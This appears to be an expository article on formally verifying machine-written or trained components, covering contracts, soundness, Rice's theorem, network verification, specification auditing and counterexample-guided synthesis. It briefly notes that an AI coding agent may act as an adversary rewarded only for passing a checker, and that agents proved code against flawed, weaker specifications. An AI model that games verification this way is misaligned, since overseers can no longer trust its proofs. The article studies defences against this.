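# Verifying the behaviour of systems that engineers did not construct

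## What can be proved about a component nobody designed

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program, circuit or other engineered system behaves as a precise written specification requires. It was developed for systems that people had designed, where an engineer wrote the code, knew its purpose and could answer questions from the people checking it. Much software is no longer produced that way. Language models write programs on request, and *TrustedCode* (Danial, 2026) cites reports that AI-generated code makes up about 30% of Python contributions to the code host GitHub. Synthesis tools search for code that satisfies a list of constraints. Training sets a neural network's numerical weights, often millions of them, without a person choosing any of the values. A *synthesised component* is a program or model produced by an automated process of this kind, without a person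 designing it step by step. Engineers also use libraries and compiled binaries from other firms, whose designers they cannot consult.

A proof about a component nobody designed depends on the program text or the weights, the rules of the language or the arithmetic, and the statement to establish. It doesn't depend on who or what made the component. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) argues that neural networks can in principle be formally verified, even though a machine writes or trains them, because they follow a precise sequence of instructions. In the project described in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026), AI agents wrote every line of code and every proof. A person decides what to build and reviews the statements to prove, but nobody reviews the code or the proofs, which count only if one of two checking tools, Isabelle or Verus, accepts them. Philipp assumes that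 an agent may behave like an adversary rewarded only for passing the check.

### The basic terms, on one small program

Kosmatov, Prevosto and Signoles (2013), in *Proof of Programs with Frama-C*, a course on a verification toolset for the C language, start from a function that returns the absolute value of a whole number:

```c
int abs(int x) {
  if (x >= 0) return x;
  return -x;
}
```

A *specification* states precisely what a component must do, and an engineer checks the component against it. For a function, it is usually a contract with a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the result. The postcondition here is that the result equals x when x is at least 0, and −x otherwise. There is no precondition yet, so the contract covers every input.

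The code looks right, but the proof fails because a 32-bit integer runs from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. The lowest value has no positive counterpart, so negating it overflows. That input is a *counterexample*, a concrete input or run on which the component breaks its specification. Training slides from MERCE, Mitsubishi Electric's European research centre, fix the contract by adding the precondition that x is at least −2,147,483,647. That leaves two *proof obligations*, logical statements that must hold for the program to meet its contract. There is one for each branch of the "if", and both are now easy to prove.

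Testing would probably have missed the fault. Only one input in 4,294,967,296 fails, so a million random tests have roughly one chance in 4,300 of hitting it. An engineer could test every value of a single integer in about four seconds at a billion tests per second, but testing every input to a function of two such integers would take 585 years at the same rate.

A checker is *sound* if everything it accepts as proved is true. A checker that treated C integers as the unbounded integers of mathematics would wrongly accept the original contract, so it would be unsound for C. A checker is *complete* if it can prove every true statement within its scope, given enough time. Many useful checkers are incomplete because they work with an *over-approximation*, a simpler set that contains every behaviour the component can show and possibly some it cannot. Suppose x lies between −5 and 3, and a crude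 analysis ignores the "if" and uses only the fact that the result is either x or −x. The analysis then gives a range of −5 to 5. Every actual result is inside that range, so "never above 5" follows. "Never negative" is also true of the function, but the range includes negative numbers, so the analysis cannot prove it and raises a false alarm.

When engineers have to give up one of the two properties, they mostly give up completeness, because a false alarm does less harm than a missed error. Bertrand Meyer, writing in Communications of the ACM, agrees but adds that users soon abandon a tool that raises too many false alarms. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University reverses these terms in one of its guidelines, calling a tool "complete" when it misses no violation and "sound" when it raises no false alarm.

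The *trusted base* is everything that a proof assumes to be correct but does not establish. For the absolute-value function, it includes the checker, its model of C arithmetic, the compiler, and the contract. Any of these can be wrong. Philipp found soundness defects in three proof checkers and five solvers (programs that decide whether a logical formula can be true), including z3, which the Verus tool relies on. The contract can also be too weak. If the postcondition required only that the result be at least 0, a function that always returns 0 would pass.

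### What goes missing with the designer

A contract for an absolute-value function is easy to write because everybody knows what an absolute value is. Blanchard (2020), in *Introduction to C program proof with Frama-C and its WP plugin*, sorts bugs by whether the program violates the rules of the language, the specification, or the intention behind the specification. Proof removes the first two kinds. Removing the third requires knowing the intention, and for a synthesised component the only record of it may be a prompt or a set of training examples. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) points out that a program can verify and still be wrong if the formal specification admits an input-output pair that the informal request excludes. For some components, a full specification is hard to imagine. Bollig observes that anyone who could write down which pictures show a dog would probably not need a network to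 classify them. Engineers then prove narrower properties, such as that small changes to a picture do not change its label.

A designer also knows why a loop works. Take one that adds up n sensor readings, each between −1000 and 1000, using the function above:

```c
int total = 0;
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
  total += abs(a[i]);
```

To prove that the total never overflows, an engineer needs an *invariant*, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. Here the invariant is that after i steps, the total lies between 0 and 1000 × i. This holds before the first step, and each step adds at most 1000, so the total fits in a 32-bit integer as long as n is at most 2,147,483. The loop's designer presumably had some such limit in mind, but an engineer who didn't design the loop has to find both the invariant and the limit.

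Modular structure makes the proof smaller. The argument about the loop used only the absolute-value function's contract, not its code. Compilers obscure the boundaries between modules when they merge functions, and an ordinary neural network has few such boundaries because every neuron in a layer takes input from all the neurons in the previous layer.

The code also may not show why a choice was made. Suppose the code that calls the function never checks for −2,147,483,648. Perhaps the sensor cannot produce that value, or perhaps nobody thought of it. The code is identical either way, but only the first explanation justifies the precondition.

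An engineer can try to reconstruct the component's invariants and specification. A wrong invariant does no harm, because a sound checker rejects any condition that some step fails to preserve, but the checker does not detect a wrong specification.

### Rice's theorem and what it leaves possible

In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice proved that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can examine an arbitrary program in a general-purpose language and always stop with the right answer on whether it has that property. People often take this result to settle what can be proved about a program's behaviour.

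Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, argues that no gatekeeper can always decide correctly, from the code alone, whether a program will ever perform a forbidden operation. Suppose a perfect gatekeeper existed. Take any program M with any input, and write a new program that first runs M on that input with no visible effect and then performs the forbidden operation. The new program is safe exactly when M runs forever on that input. The gatekeeper could therefore decide whether any program halts on any input, which Alan Turing had already shown no algorithm can do.

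Running a program long enough will confirm any violation of a prohibition of this sort, but no amount of running can confirm that the program will never violate it. Pérez-Acle's example is a short program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upward and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true. Mathematicians know of no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, but that does not prove the program is safe.

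Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure for all programs, but it still allows proofs about a particular program, as the absolute-value function shows. Pérez-Acle's paper gives another example. For any sound set of checking rules, one can write a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety under those rules and misbehaves if it finds one. Sound rules can never certify this program, so the search never ends and the program is safe. This argument proves the program safe, given that the rules are sound, even though the rules themselves cannot certify it. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) reaches a related limit by a different method. It shows that any fixed sound verifier has a level of complexity beyond which it cannot certify compliant cases. This paper, too, describes a shift towards checking individual instances.

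Engineers can work within the theorem's limits in several ways. They may use a tool that sometimes answers "unknown". Lecture slides from the University of Maryland list the possible drawbacks of automatic analysis as running forever, raising false alarms and missing errors, and note that tools tend to show only the last two. Engineers may also require the producer of the code to supply a proof with it, since checking a proof always finishes, while finding one can take forever. Or they may accept only components built in a restricted way. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) stresses that the theorem concerns arbitrary systems, and that joining proven parts by operations that preserve the property yields an endless supply of proven systems.

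The theorem also stops applying when a program has a time or memory limit, though this helps less than it sounds. Every question about a finite machine has a computable answer, but a program with 100 bits of state has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ configurations, and stepping through them at a billion per second would take some 40 trillion years. Pérez-Acle proves that, in the worst case, no always-correct checker can do substantially better than running the program for the whole time limit. Such cases seem to be rare. In simulations on 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the obstruction was typical only of adversarial cases. Random programs are a poor stand-in for code that a language model writes, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive for such code.

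### Three kinds of access

How an engineer can go about a proof depends on what is open to inspection. With **readable code**, meaning source text or machine code that a tool can decode, every step of the computation has a defined meaning. The main methods are:

- deductive proof, which turns the code and its contract into proof obligations for a solver or a proof assistant;
- abstract interpretation, which computes an over-approximation of all runs;
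- bounded model checking, which searches every run up to a fixed length for a counterexample.

In a **trained network whose weights are known but not understood**, the arithmetic is explicit but its purpose is unclear. Bollig gives two tiny networks, each with two inputs, three hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs and replaces a negative sum with 0 (an operation called ReLU). The first network has weights of 1, 0 and −1 and computes the larger of its two inputs. The second has weights such as 0.33 and 1.13, and it is much less clear what it computes. It returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, and 9.026 for 4 and 9, which suggests that it also computes the maximum. For −100 and −100, however, its weights give 0.07, while the maximum is −100.

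Something exact is still provable. When both inputs lie between 0 and 10, only three combinations of active units can occur, and within each the output is a linear formula. Working out the three formulas shows that the output is never more than 0.853 above the true maximum (the worst case is 10 and 0) and never more than 0.006 below it. That covers infinitely many inputs, and nobody had to understand the weights. Bollig proves that an algorithm can settle every question of this kind about ReLU networks without feedback, because each one translates into linear arithmetic over the real numbers. The cost is another matter, since checking such a network is NP-complete even for simple properties. Melo and colleagues add that the certainty can vanish once a programmer puts the network inside an open-ended loop, as in an AI agent. The methods are:

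- exact encoding, which hands the network to a solver as a set of constraints;
- bound propagation, which pushes a range of inputs through the layers and over-approximates the outputs.

Like the C contract, the network properties in *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) require every input that satisfies the precondition to give an output that satisfies the postcondition. A verifier may confirm that a property holds, return a counterexample, or stop without a conclusion.

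A component may also be one that **engineers can only query**, such as a model behind a commercial interface. Observed answers alone cannot establish what it will do on an input that nobody has tried, unless some outside assumption links the two. The remaining methods also work for the more open components:

- sampling, which estimates how often the component fails;
- run-time enforcement, which checks each output before it takes effect;
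- surrogate modelling, which analyses a simpler model fitted to the component's answers.

### Grades of guarantee

A *formal guarantee* is a statement proved for every case in a stated range, relative to stated assumptions. A *semi-formal method* uses a precise specification but does not prove the result for every case. Together they cover five grades of result that differ widely in strength, and the loop above can illustrate all five.

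**Proved for all inputs** is the strongest kind of claim. The invariant shows that the total never overflows when all readings are between −1000 and 1000 and n is at most 2,147,483. These limits and the trusted base are part of the claim.

**Proved up to a bound** means that a tool has covered every case up to some size or number of steps. A search over all arrays of up to 100 readings would correctly find no overflow, but overflow becomes possible at 2,147,484 readings. Philipp lists security analyses whose best results have this form, such as the absence of timing violations in a binary up to a bound.

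A claim that is **bounded in probability** rests on samples. A *confidence bound* is a limit on a failure rate, computed by a procedure that is wrong with at most a stated probability. If a million independent, uniformly random inputs to the absolute-value function produce no failure, an engineer can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in a million, because at any higher rate the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%. The true rate is about 1 in 4.3 billion, so the bound is correct even though the test missed the bug. The bound applies only to inputs sampled the same way. The function may fail every day if it takes input from a sensor that uses −2,147,483,648 as its code for "no reading".

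A guarantee can also be enforced at run time by a check around the component. Melo and colleagues describe a filter that passes an output on if a judging function approves it and otherwise substitutes a harmless default. Nothing needs to be proved about the component except that it always finishes. A filter around a component meant to compute absolute values could ensure that no negative number reaches the caller, but it could not make the substituted number correct. The guarantee is only as good as the judging function, and Melo and colleagues say that defining this function is the main practical difficulty.

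**Tested** means that the component gave acceptable results on the inputs somebody tried. Unless those inputs were drawn according to a rule, the results cannot be used to estimate a failure rate. Blanchard warns that testers often leave out unexpected uses, which are generally the most dangerous. If the specification is right, a failed test is a counterexample that proves the component faulty, however the input was chosen.

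## Stating what the component must do

An engineer specifying someone else's component can start from what the rest of the system requires. The loop that adds up sensor readings relies on the absolute-value function returning a number between 0 and 1000, and that requirement justifies part of the contract even if nobody knows why the function's code looks as it does. Manuals, older versions and examples of accepted output can supply more of the contract. The specification can take several forms, and depending on the form, a counterexample is a single input, a disagreement with another program, a whole run, or a pair of runs.

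### Forms of specification

One input is enough to refute a contract like the one for the absolute-value function. The caller is responsible for meeting the precondition, so an engineer who makes it too narrow gets an easy proof about inputs that hardly ever occur. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026), a study of contracts in the verification language Dafny, calls a specification *strong* if it allows exactly one output for every legal input, and *weak* if it allows more than one for some input. A weak specification isn't always a mistake, since a route planner, for example, may return any of several equally short routes.

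Contracts also cover code that an engineer calls but will not verify, such as a library whose source is unavailable. In *SWE-PROOF*, a study of machine-checked bug fixes, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a short contract for each existing function that a fix calls. For a function in the plotting library matplotlib, the contract requires only that one of its modes return exactly the points that define a shape, in order. A test program then ran the real function on random and hand-picked inputs, and any violation sent the contract back for revision. Such a contract may be an over-approximation, allowing behaviour the function never shows, as long as the proof about the calling code still succeeds. The contract is part of the trusted base because it has been tested but not proved.

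An older program can serve as a *reference implementation*, meaning that the new component must give the same output on every input. This suits rewrites and optimised versions, since nobody has to describe the behaviour, but the new component must also reproduce the old program's bugs. Exact agreement is usually too strict a requirement for two neural networks. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) gives a looser one for networks with five inputs between 0 and 1, requiring that the first outputs of the two networks differ by at most 0.125 for every such input.

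Input-output bounds are the standard form of specification for neural networks. They set a range for each input and require each output to stay within its own range. For a network that controls a car's brakes, an engineer might require a braking command of at least 0.8 whenever the obstacle is less than 10 metres away and the speed is between 10 and 30 metres per second. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual competition for network verifiers in which the specification file defines a counterexample instead of the required behaviour. A tool proves the property by showing that no input fits that definition.

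The units in a specification need care because, as Alberti and colleagues point out, software often rescales inputs before passing them to the network, and the network file does not record this step. If the software divides pixel values by 255, a tolerance of 0.01 at the network's input equals 2.55 grey levels in the camera image. An engineer who confuses the two scales proves a property whose tolerance is 255 times too small or too large.

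A component that keeps running needs *temporal properties*, which describe sequences of events. *LASA* (2025), a paper on verifying the security of chips, uses the example "every request is eventually followed by a grant". In temporal logic this is G(request → F grant), where G means "always" and F means "eventually". No finite run can refute this property, because the grant might still come. If the engineer adds a deadline, such as ten clock cycles, a recording of eleven cycles can be a counterexample. The requirement with a deadline is also usually closer to what the chip's users need.

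Some requirements relate two runs of the same component. Monotonicity, for example, requires that at a given speed, a shorter distance to the obstacle never leads to weaker braking. Neither a command of 0.4 at 20 metres nor one of 0.6 at 30 metres violates this requirement alone, but together they are a counterexample. Logicians call such requirements *hyperproperties*. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) treats global robustness, which limits how much the outputs for any two similar inputs may differ, as another example. An engineer can turn a hyperproperty into an ordinary property by treating two copies of the component as a single larger component with two inputs. The competition's original specification format could not express this. Ladner and colleagues report that its successor, released in 2026, allows one property to refer to several networks.

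### Sorting, one clause at a time

Suppose an engineer asks a language model for a function that sorts a list of whole numbers and writes the postcondition "the output is ordered", meaning that no element is larger than the next. For the input [3,1,2], the correct output [1,2,3] satisfies this, but so does [0,0,0]. A function that ignores its input and returns zeros would have a valid proof. Each clause that the engineer adds removes some wrong outputs:

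| Postcondition | A wrong output that still passes |
|---|---|
| The output is ordered | [ ] for [3,1,2] |
| … and has the same length as the input | [0,0,0] for [3,1,2] |
| … and every output value occurs in the input | [1,1,1] for [3,1,2] |
| … and every input value occurs in the output | [1,3,3] for [3,1,1] |
| The output is ordered and is a permutation of the input | none |

A permutation contains each value as often as the original does. The fourth row shows why the clause has to count occurrences, because [3,1,1] and [1,3,3] have the same length and the same distinct values, but one of the 1s has become a 3. With the permutation clause, the specification is strong, since only one ordered list contains each value a given number of times.

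The same two clauses allow more than one result when sorting records. If an engineer sorts customers by age and two customers are both 40, either may come first. If the code that uses the list depends on ties keeping their original order, the engineer has to add a clause requiring it.

### Why "recognises a pedestrian" has no such statement

The sorting clauses refer only to numbers in the input and the output. A camera image is also a list of numbers, but "pedestrian", like "dog" earlier, has no definition in terms of those numbers. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) starts from the dictionary definition, "a person going on foot", and finds that any definition outside mathematics remains ambiguous.

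*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) uses pedestrians to show the limits of partial definitions. An object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing, is very probably a pedestrian, but this description leaves out a person in a wheelchair. Practically every pedestrian is less than 8 feet tall, but so are dogs and dustbins. Neither condition can be checked on an image, because "leg" and "torso", like "pedestrian", have no definition in terms of pixels. The paper calls this the grounding problem.

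Engineers do have human-labelled examples. The white paper argues that the dataset must therefore count as part of the specification and meet the same standards of correctness and completeness as the rest of it. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) also treats training data as an implicit specification, but describes it as mathematically imprecise. Even a million labelled pictures define the correct answers only for those pictures, while a proof needs a rule that covers all other pictures too.

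The usual substitute, as Alberti and colleagues note, is *local robustness*, which requires the network to give every image within a distance ε of a reference image x the same label as x. This is the small-changes property from the previous section, and it is a much weaker claim than recognition. A network that answers "no pedestrian" to every image is locally robust everywhere, even though it misses every pedestrian. Engineers therefore have to pair the property with a correct label for x, and even then it covers only the neighbourhoods of the chosen images. Another provable substitute is invariance, which requires, for example, that the answer stay the same when the contents of the picture move one pixel to the right.

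A different approach replaces the requirement with a stricter one that engineers can state. A car that avoids every solid object doesn't need to know which of them are pedestrians, though it may brake for a plastic bag. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* suggests running a conventionally programmed object detector alongside the trained classifier and making only the detector responsible for safety. The paper is cautious about whether "object or no object" can be specified completely.

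The rest of the original requirement becomes a performance target. In *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, Czarnecki and Salay (2019) want this target to specify a detection range and limits on uncertainty and timing for each driving scenario. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for an emergency braking system, the pedestrian detector must identify pedestrians whenever the radar estimates less than 4 seconds to a collision. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, that means any pedestrian less than 40 metres away. The 4-second threshold is exact, but a person still has to decide which scenes contain a pedestrian, so the evidence can only be a failure rate on labelled scenes. Showing that detection at 40 metres prevents a collision also requires an environment model, with its own assumptions about brakes and roads.

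### Checking the specification before using it

A proof does not expose a wrong specification, so engineers can run five checks on the specification before attempting a proof, roughly in order of effort: vacuity, known cases, seeded faults, independent versions and expert reading.

A contract is vacuous if no input satisfies its precondition, because every program then meets it. For example, a search function may require a non-empty, strictly increasing array a, which an engineer mistakenly writes as "for all positions i and j, a[i] < a[j]". The condition "if i comes before j" is missing, so the formula also covers i = j and requires a[0] to be less than itself. To test for this, the engineer asks the verifier to prove "false" from the precondition. If the proof succeeds, the precondition is contradictory. Silva and colleagues, who use the same test, warn that a failed proof doesn't show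 that the precondition can be satisfied, since the solver may have missed the contradiction. The engineer can show that by finding one concrete input that satisfies it. The postcondition can also be impossible to meet for some legal input, in which case no correct program exists.

A temporal property can pass vacuously too. "Every request is eventually followed by a grant" is true of a chip that never receives a request. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) describes a test that replaces one condition in the formula with "false" and checks the formula again. If "grant" becomes "false" and the property still holds, no request ever occurred. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) quotes Beer and colleagues, in whose experience about 20% of specifications pass vacuously in the first verification runs on a new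 hardware design, and each such pass points to a real problem.

The engineer next checks the postcondition against pairs of inputs and outputs already known to be correct or incorrect, which requires no implementation. For the input [3,1,2], it must accept the output [1,2,3] and reject [0,0,0] and [1,1,1]. The specification is too strict if it rejects a correct pair and too loose if it accepts an incorrect one. Empty lists, duplicates and extreme values are worth including. When the task is to repair a fault, the old code can serve as a known bad case. Ma and colleagues accept a specification only if the unrepaired program fails to verify against it.

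Fault seeding generates more bad cases automatically. A tool makes a small change to a program that verifies, such as replacing "<" with "≤" or deleting a block, and runs the verifier again. If the altered program still verifies, the specification may be too weak to detect the change. Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025), in *MutDafny*, give the example of a function that should return the elements common to two arrays. Its postcondition required every returned element to be in both arrays, but did not require every common element to be returned. After the tool deleted the block that collects elements, the function always returned an empty list and still verified. Changing "if" to "if and only if" in the postcondition fixed this. Across 794 Dafny programs, manual inspection of 284 changes that still verified revealed five weak specifications.

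Many surviving changes are harmless because they leave the program's behaviour the same. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of postconditions, avoids most of these by keeping only altered programs that fail the original tests. Silva and colleagues go further by looking for an input on which the original and altered programs, both verified, give different results, which proves that the specification is weak. In one case, a function computes how many rungs to add to a ladder, but its postcondition requires only that the answer be at least 0. The original returns 462 for a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, yet a version that always returns 0 also verifies.

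Silva and colleagues also prove that a specification is strong by calling the function twice on the same input and using the verifier to show, from the contract alone, that the results are equal. Of 3,910 verified methods from two benchmarks, 3,323 had weak specifications. A language model had assigned the labels in one of the benchmarks. In that benchmark's single-method files, 252 of the 359 specifications labelled "strong" were weak. These methods are exercises, but the problem also occurs in real systems. Silva and colleagues cite an earlier study in which researchers switched off the removal of duplicate requests in IronFleet, a verified distributed system. IronFleet still passed verification because its specification never required it to execute each request only once.

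### Independent versions and the CLEVER audit

Two people or models who formalise the same request separately are less likely to make the same mistake. An engineer can use a proof tool to check whether their specifications are equivalent, and investigate if they are not. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) applied this comparison to CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming problems for the proof assistant Lean. Each problem has an English description and a human-written reference specification. Three AI agents, built on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, wrote their own specifications from the description and tried to prove them equivalent to the reference. If they failed, they had to say where the fault lay and justify that conclusion.

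The audit found 80 of the 161 reference specifications arguably wrong, and the CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding. Earlier automated testing had flagged only 18 entries. Of the 80, 48 contained a recurring kind of mistake in writing Lean. Fifteen problems used "P and Q" where "if P then Q" belonged. In the sorting example, "the list is non-empty and the first output is the smallest" has this fault. It is false for an empty list, so no program can satisfy it for every list. Another 12 had the wrong order of operations. The most common remaining error was a misreading of the English description.

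Proving code correct was a poor way to find these errors. Sosso and colleagues count 81 flawed entries, including one whose specification relied on a faulty helper definition. The Claude agent proved an implementation correct against the flawed specification in 34 of them (42%), the GPT-5.4 agent in 33 (41%) and the Kimi agent in 24 (30%). The agents did this more often when the flaw weakened the specification, because a weaker requirement is easier to meet. The implementations may well have met the English description, but the proofs did not establish that.

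Comparing two specifications can miss an error that both contain. The agents proved a few flawed references equivalent to specifications that repeated the flaw. CLEVER's equivalence theorem is also too lenient. It requires only that any program meeting one specification on all inputs also meet the other on all inputs, and vice versa, which is trivially true if no program can meet either. Two of the Claude agent's equivalence proofs were trivial for this reason. Sosso and colleagues recommend comparing the specifications input by input, or requiring a working program for each.

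For 13 entries, the two specifications differed because the English had more than one reasonable meaning. No tool can determine which meaning was intended, so an engineer has to ask a domain expert. Having the expert read the formula alone is unlikely to be enough. People wrote CLEVER's reference specifications, and people had also labelled 19 of the weak specifications in Silva and colleagues' data as strong. The engineer learns more by showing the expert concrete consequences, such as what the component returns for an empty list, how it orders ties, and whether it treats −2,147,483,648 as a possible reading or a code for "no reading". One specification in Silva and colleagues' data passed the test for strength and allowed exactly one output per input, but that output was not what the task description asked for, which only someone who knew the task could notice.

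### What a correct specification is worth

SWE-PROOF measures how much a good specification helps an AI agent on real software. Ma and colleagues started from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from Python projects, each with a known correct patch and tests hidden from the agent. For each of three verifiers (Nagini, Velvet and Lean), a language model that could see the correct patch wrote a formal specification for each issue and translated the repaired code into the verifier's language. The repaired code had to pass verification, while the old code and most versions with seeded faults had to fail. Other language models then tried to construct a wrong program that would pass or a correct one that would fail. For one matplotlib issue, where part of a plot was cut off, the specification requires a box that contains every point and has a point on each side, since the first condition alone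 would allow an enormous box.

Ma and colleagues then gave the issues to Claude Opus 4.8 under several conditions. The figures for formal specifications are averages over the three verifiers:

| What the agent had | Passed the hidden tests | Also passed a stricter check |
|---|---|---|
| The issue only | 85.0% | 58.2% (audit) |
| A verifier, and a specification it wrote itself | 84.8% | 84.7% (proof against its own specification) |
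| A verifier and the correct formal specification | 95.1% | 94.2% (proof against the correct specification) |
| The correct specification in structured English | 97.8% | 80.0% (audit) |

In the audit, language models wrote new tests to separate the agent's patch from the known correct one. A test counted only if the correct patch passed it and the agent's patch failed. These tests overturned 134 of the 425 patches that had passed the hidden tests, or nearly a third. The paper reports this as 26.8% of the passing patches, but that is the share of all 500 tasks. Some overturned patches may differ from the correct one only on inputs whose handling the issue didn't specify, so the person who reported the issue might not consider all of them defective.

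The correct formal specification raised the pass rate by about 10 points. Some of that gain came from showing agents where to make the change. Agents given only the location reached 88.2%, which leaves about 7 points for the rest of the specification. Structured English did better on the hidden tests, but the audit then lowered its score by 17.8 points. The 94.2% for formal specifications and the 80.0% for structured English are not directly comparable, because the patches were checked differently. Formal patches needed a proof, and a majority of three model judges had to agree that the verified code matched the Python patch. Structured English patches were searched for any difference from the reference.

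Agents gained nothing from writing their own specifications, although they nearly always proved that their code met them. An agent that overlooks part of an issue tends to leave the same part out of the specification, so the proof shows only that the incomplete code matches the incomplete specification. When Ma and colleagues had the agent write only a specification and a program to match, 56% of the specifications passed an audit by other models. The main fault, in 42.5% of cases, was that the specification covered too few of the functions the fix had to change, though it was usually right about those it did cover. The verdicts come from language models, and Ma and colleagues call them evidence rather than proof. They also tested only one agent model.

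The quality of the agent's specification helped predict whether its patch would pass the hidden tests. Specifications failed the audit in 92.3% of the cases where the patch failed those tests, and in 50.5% of the cases where it passed. About 85% of patches passed, so a patch has roughly a 25% chance of failing the hidden tests if its specification fails the audit, and about a 3% chance if its specification passes.

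## Proving code that a model or synthesis tool wrote

An engineer who has a specification can ask a language model for both a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. In this arrangement, called *generate-and-check*, an untrusted generator proposes the code and the proof, and a small trusted checker accepts or rejects them. A sound checker rejects every false proof, so nobody has to verify the generator, and a poor generator only wastes time. The checker has to run on every output, because one accepted program is no evidence that the next is correct.

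### From proof-carrying code to language models

George Necula and Peter Lee proposed *proof-carrying code* in 1996 for programs from untrusted suppliers. One of their examples was a packet filter, a small program that runs inside an operating system and decides which network packets to pass on. The operating system has a safety policy that limits, for instance, which memory a filter may read. The supplier sends the filter's machine code with a proof that it obeys the policy. The operating system uses the code it received to work out what statement must be proved, then checks the proof step by step. If someone alters the code on the way, the statement changes and the old proof usually fails. If the proof still succeeds, the altered code also obeys the policy.

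In *counterexample-guided synthesis*, which Armando Solar-Lezama and colleagues developed in the mid-2000s, the checker also helps to find the program. A generator proposes a candidate that is correct on every example collected so far. The checker then looks for a counterexample. If it finds one, it adds that input to the examples, and the generator proposes a new candidate.

Suppose the task is to compute the maximum of two whole numbers x and y. The specification requires a result that is at least x, at least y, and equal to one of them. The generator may use x, y, x + y, or "if p ≤ q then r else s", where each of the four letters stands for x or y. That gives 19 candidates, and the generator tries the simplest first:

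| Candidate | Counterexample | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| x | x = 0, y = 1 | The result is 0, which is less than y |
| y | x = 1, y = 0 | The result is 0, which is less than x |
| x + y | x = 1, y = 1 | The result is 2, which is neither input |
| if x ≤ y then y else x | none | |

The sum reaches the checker because it gives the right answer, 1, on both earlier counterexamples. The third counterexample rules it out. Only two of the 16 conditionals fit all three examples, and both compute the maximum. The final proof has two cases. If x ≤ y, the result is y, which is at least x. Otherwise x is larger, and the result is x. The proof covers every pair of whole numbers, although the search used only three inputs.

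A language model can replace the enumeration. It proposes code that resembles programs in its training data, and it can use the checker's error messages as well as the failing inputs. *P³* (2026), a paper on this kind of *verified code generation*, observes that many systems choose a program before looking for a proof. If the program is awkward to reason about, the proof is harder to find. *P³* instead has the model plan the program and the proof together before writing either in full.

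### A loop proof in full

The program below, in Dafny, divides a by b by repeated subtraction. The variable q counts the subtractions and r holds what is left.

```dafny
method Divide(a: int, b: int) returns (q: int, r: int)
  requires a >= 0 && b > 0
  ensures a == q * b + r && 0 <= r < b
{
  q := 0; r := a;
  while r >= b
    invariant a == q * b + r && r >= 0
  {
    r := r - b; q := q + 1;
  }
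}
```

The "requires" line is the precondition and the "ensures" line is the postcondition. The invariant is a = q·b + r and r ≥ 0. A loop invariant has to meet three conditions, which Pirzada, Parsert and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification*, call initiation, consecution and sufficiency. Each gives one proof obligation:

1. **Initiation.** Before the first step, q = 0 and r = a, so the obligation is a = 0·b + a and a ≥ 0. The first part is arithmetic, and the second is in the precondition.
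2. **Consecution.** Every step must preserve the invariant. Assume that a = q·b + r, and that r ≥ b because the loop is still running. The step replaces r with r − b and q with q + 1. The new values satisfy (q + 1)·b + (r − b) = q·b + r = a, and r − b ≥ 0 because r ≥ b.
3. **Sufficiency.** When the loop stops, the invariant must imply the postcondition. The loop stops when r < b, which together with the invariant gives a = q·b + r and 0 ≤ r < b.

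A run with a = 17 and b = 5 goes through four states:

| q | r | q·b + r | Does the loop continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 0 + 17 = 17 | Yes, 17 ≥ 5 |
| 1 | 12 | 5 + 12 = 17 | Yes, 12 ≥ 5 |
| 2 | 7 | 10 + 7 = 17 | Yes, 7 ≥ 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 15 + 2 = 17 | No, 2 < 5 |

None of the three obligations uses the precondition b > 0. If b were 0, the loop would subtract 0 forever and all three would still hold, because they establish only that the answer is right *if* the loop stops. Termination needs a separate argument. r never falls below 0, and when b is at least 1, each step lowers r by at least 1, so the loop takes at most a steps. Dafny requires such an argument and can usually find it automatically for a loop this simple.

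A condition can be true throughout a run and still fail as an invariant. In the run above, q never exceeds 3, but consecution must hold for every state that satisfies the proposed condition, including states the program never reaches. The state q = 3, r = 17 satisfies "q ≤ 3", and one more step makes q equal to 4. A verifier that reports this state has found a weakness in the invariant, not a fault in the program. The condition "r ≥ 0" passes the first two obligations but fails the third because it doesn't connect q with a.

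No algorithm can find an adequate invariant for every loop, so tools guess invariants and check them. Pirzada and colleagues built such a tool for C around the model checker ESBMC. It first tries to verify the program without adding any invariant. It then compares pairs of variables and constants and keeps the comparisons that ESBMC can prove. For the division loop, this step could supply r ≥ 0 but not a = q·b + r, which relates four variables through a product. A language model proposes invariants only for the problems that remain, and ESBMC's verdicts go into the next prompt. If the tool runs out of attempts, it reports "unknown". Using an openly available 120-billion-parameter model on one local machine, the tool solved 431 of 499 problems (86.4%), and the comparisons alone settled 75 problems.

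### Solvers and interactive provers

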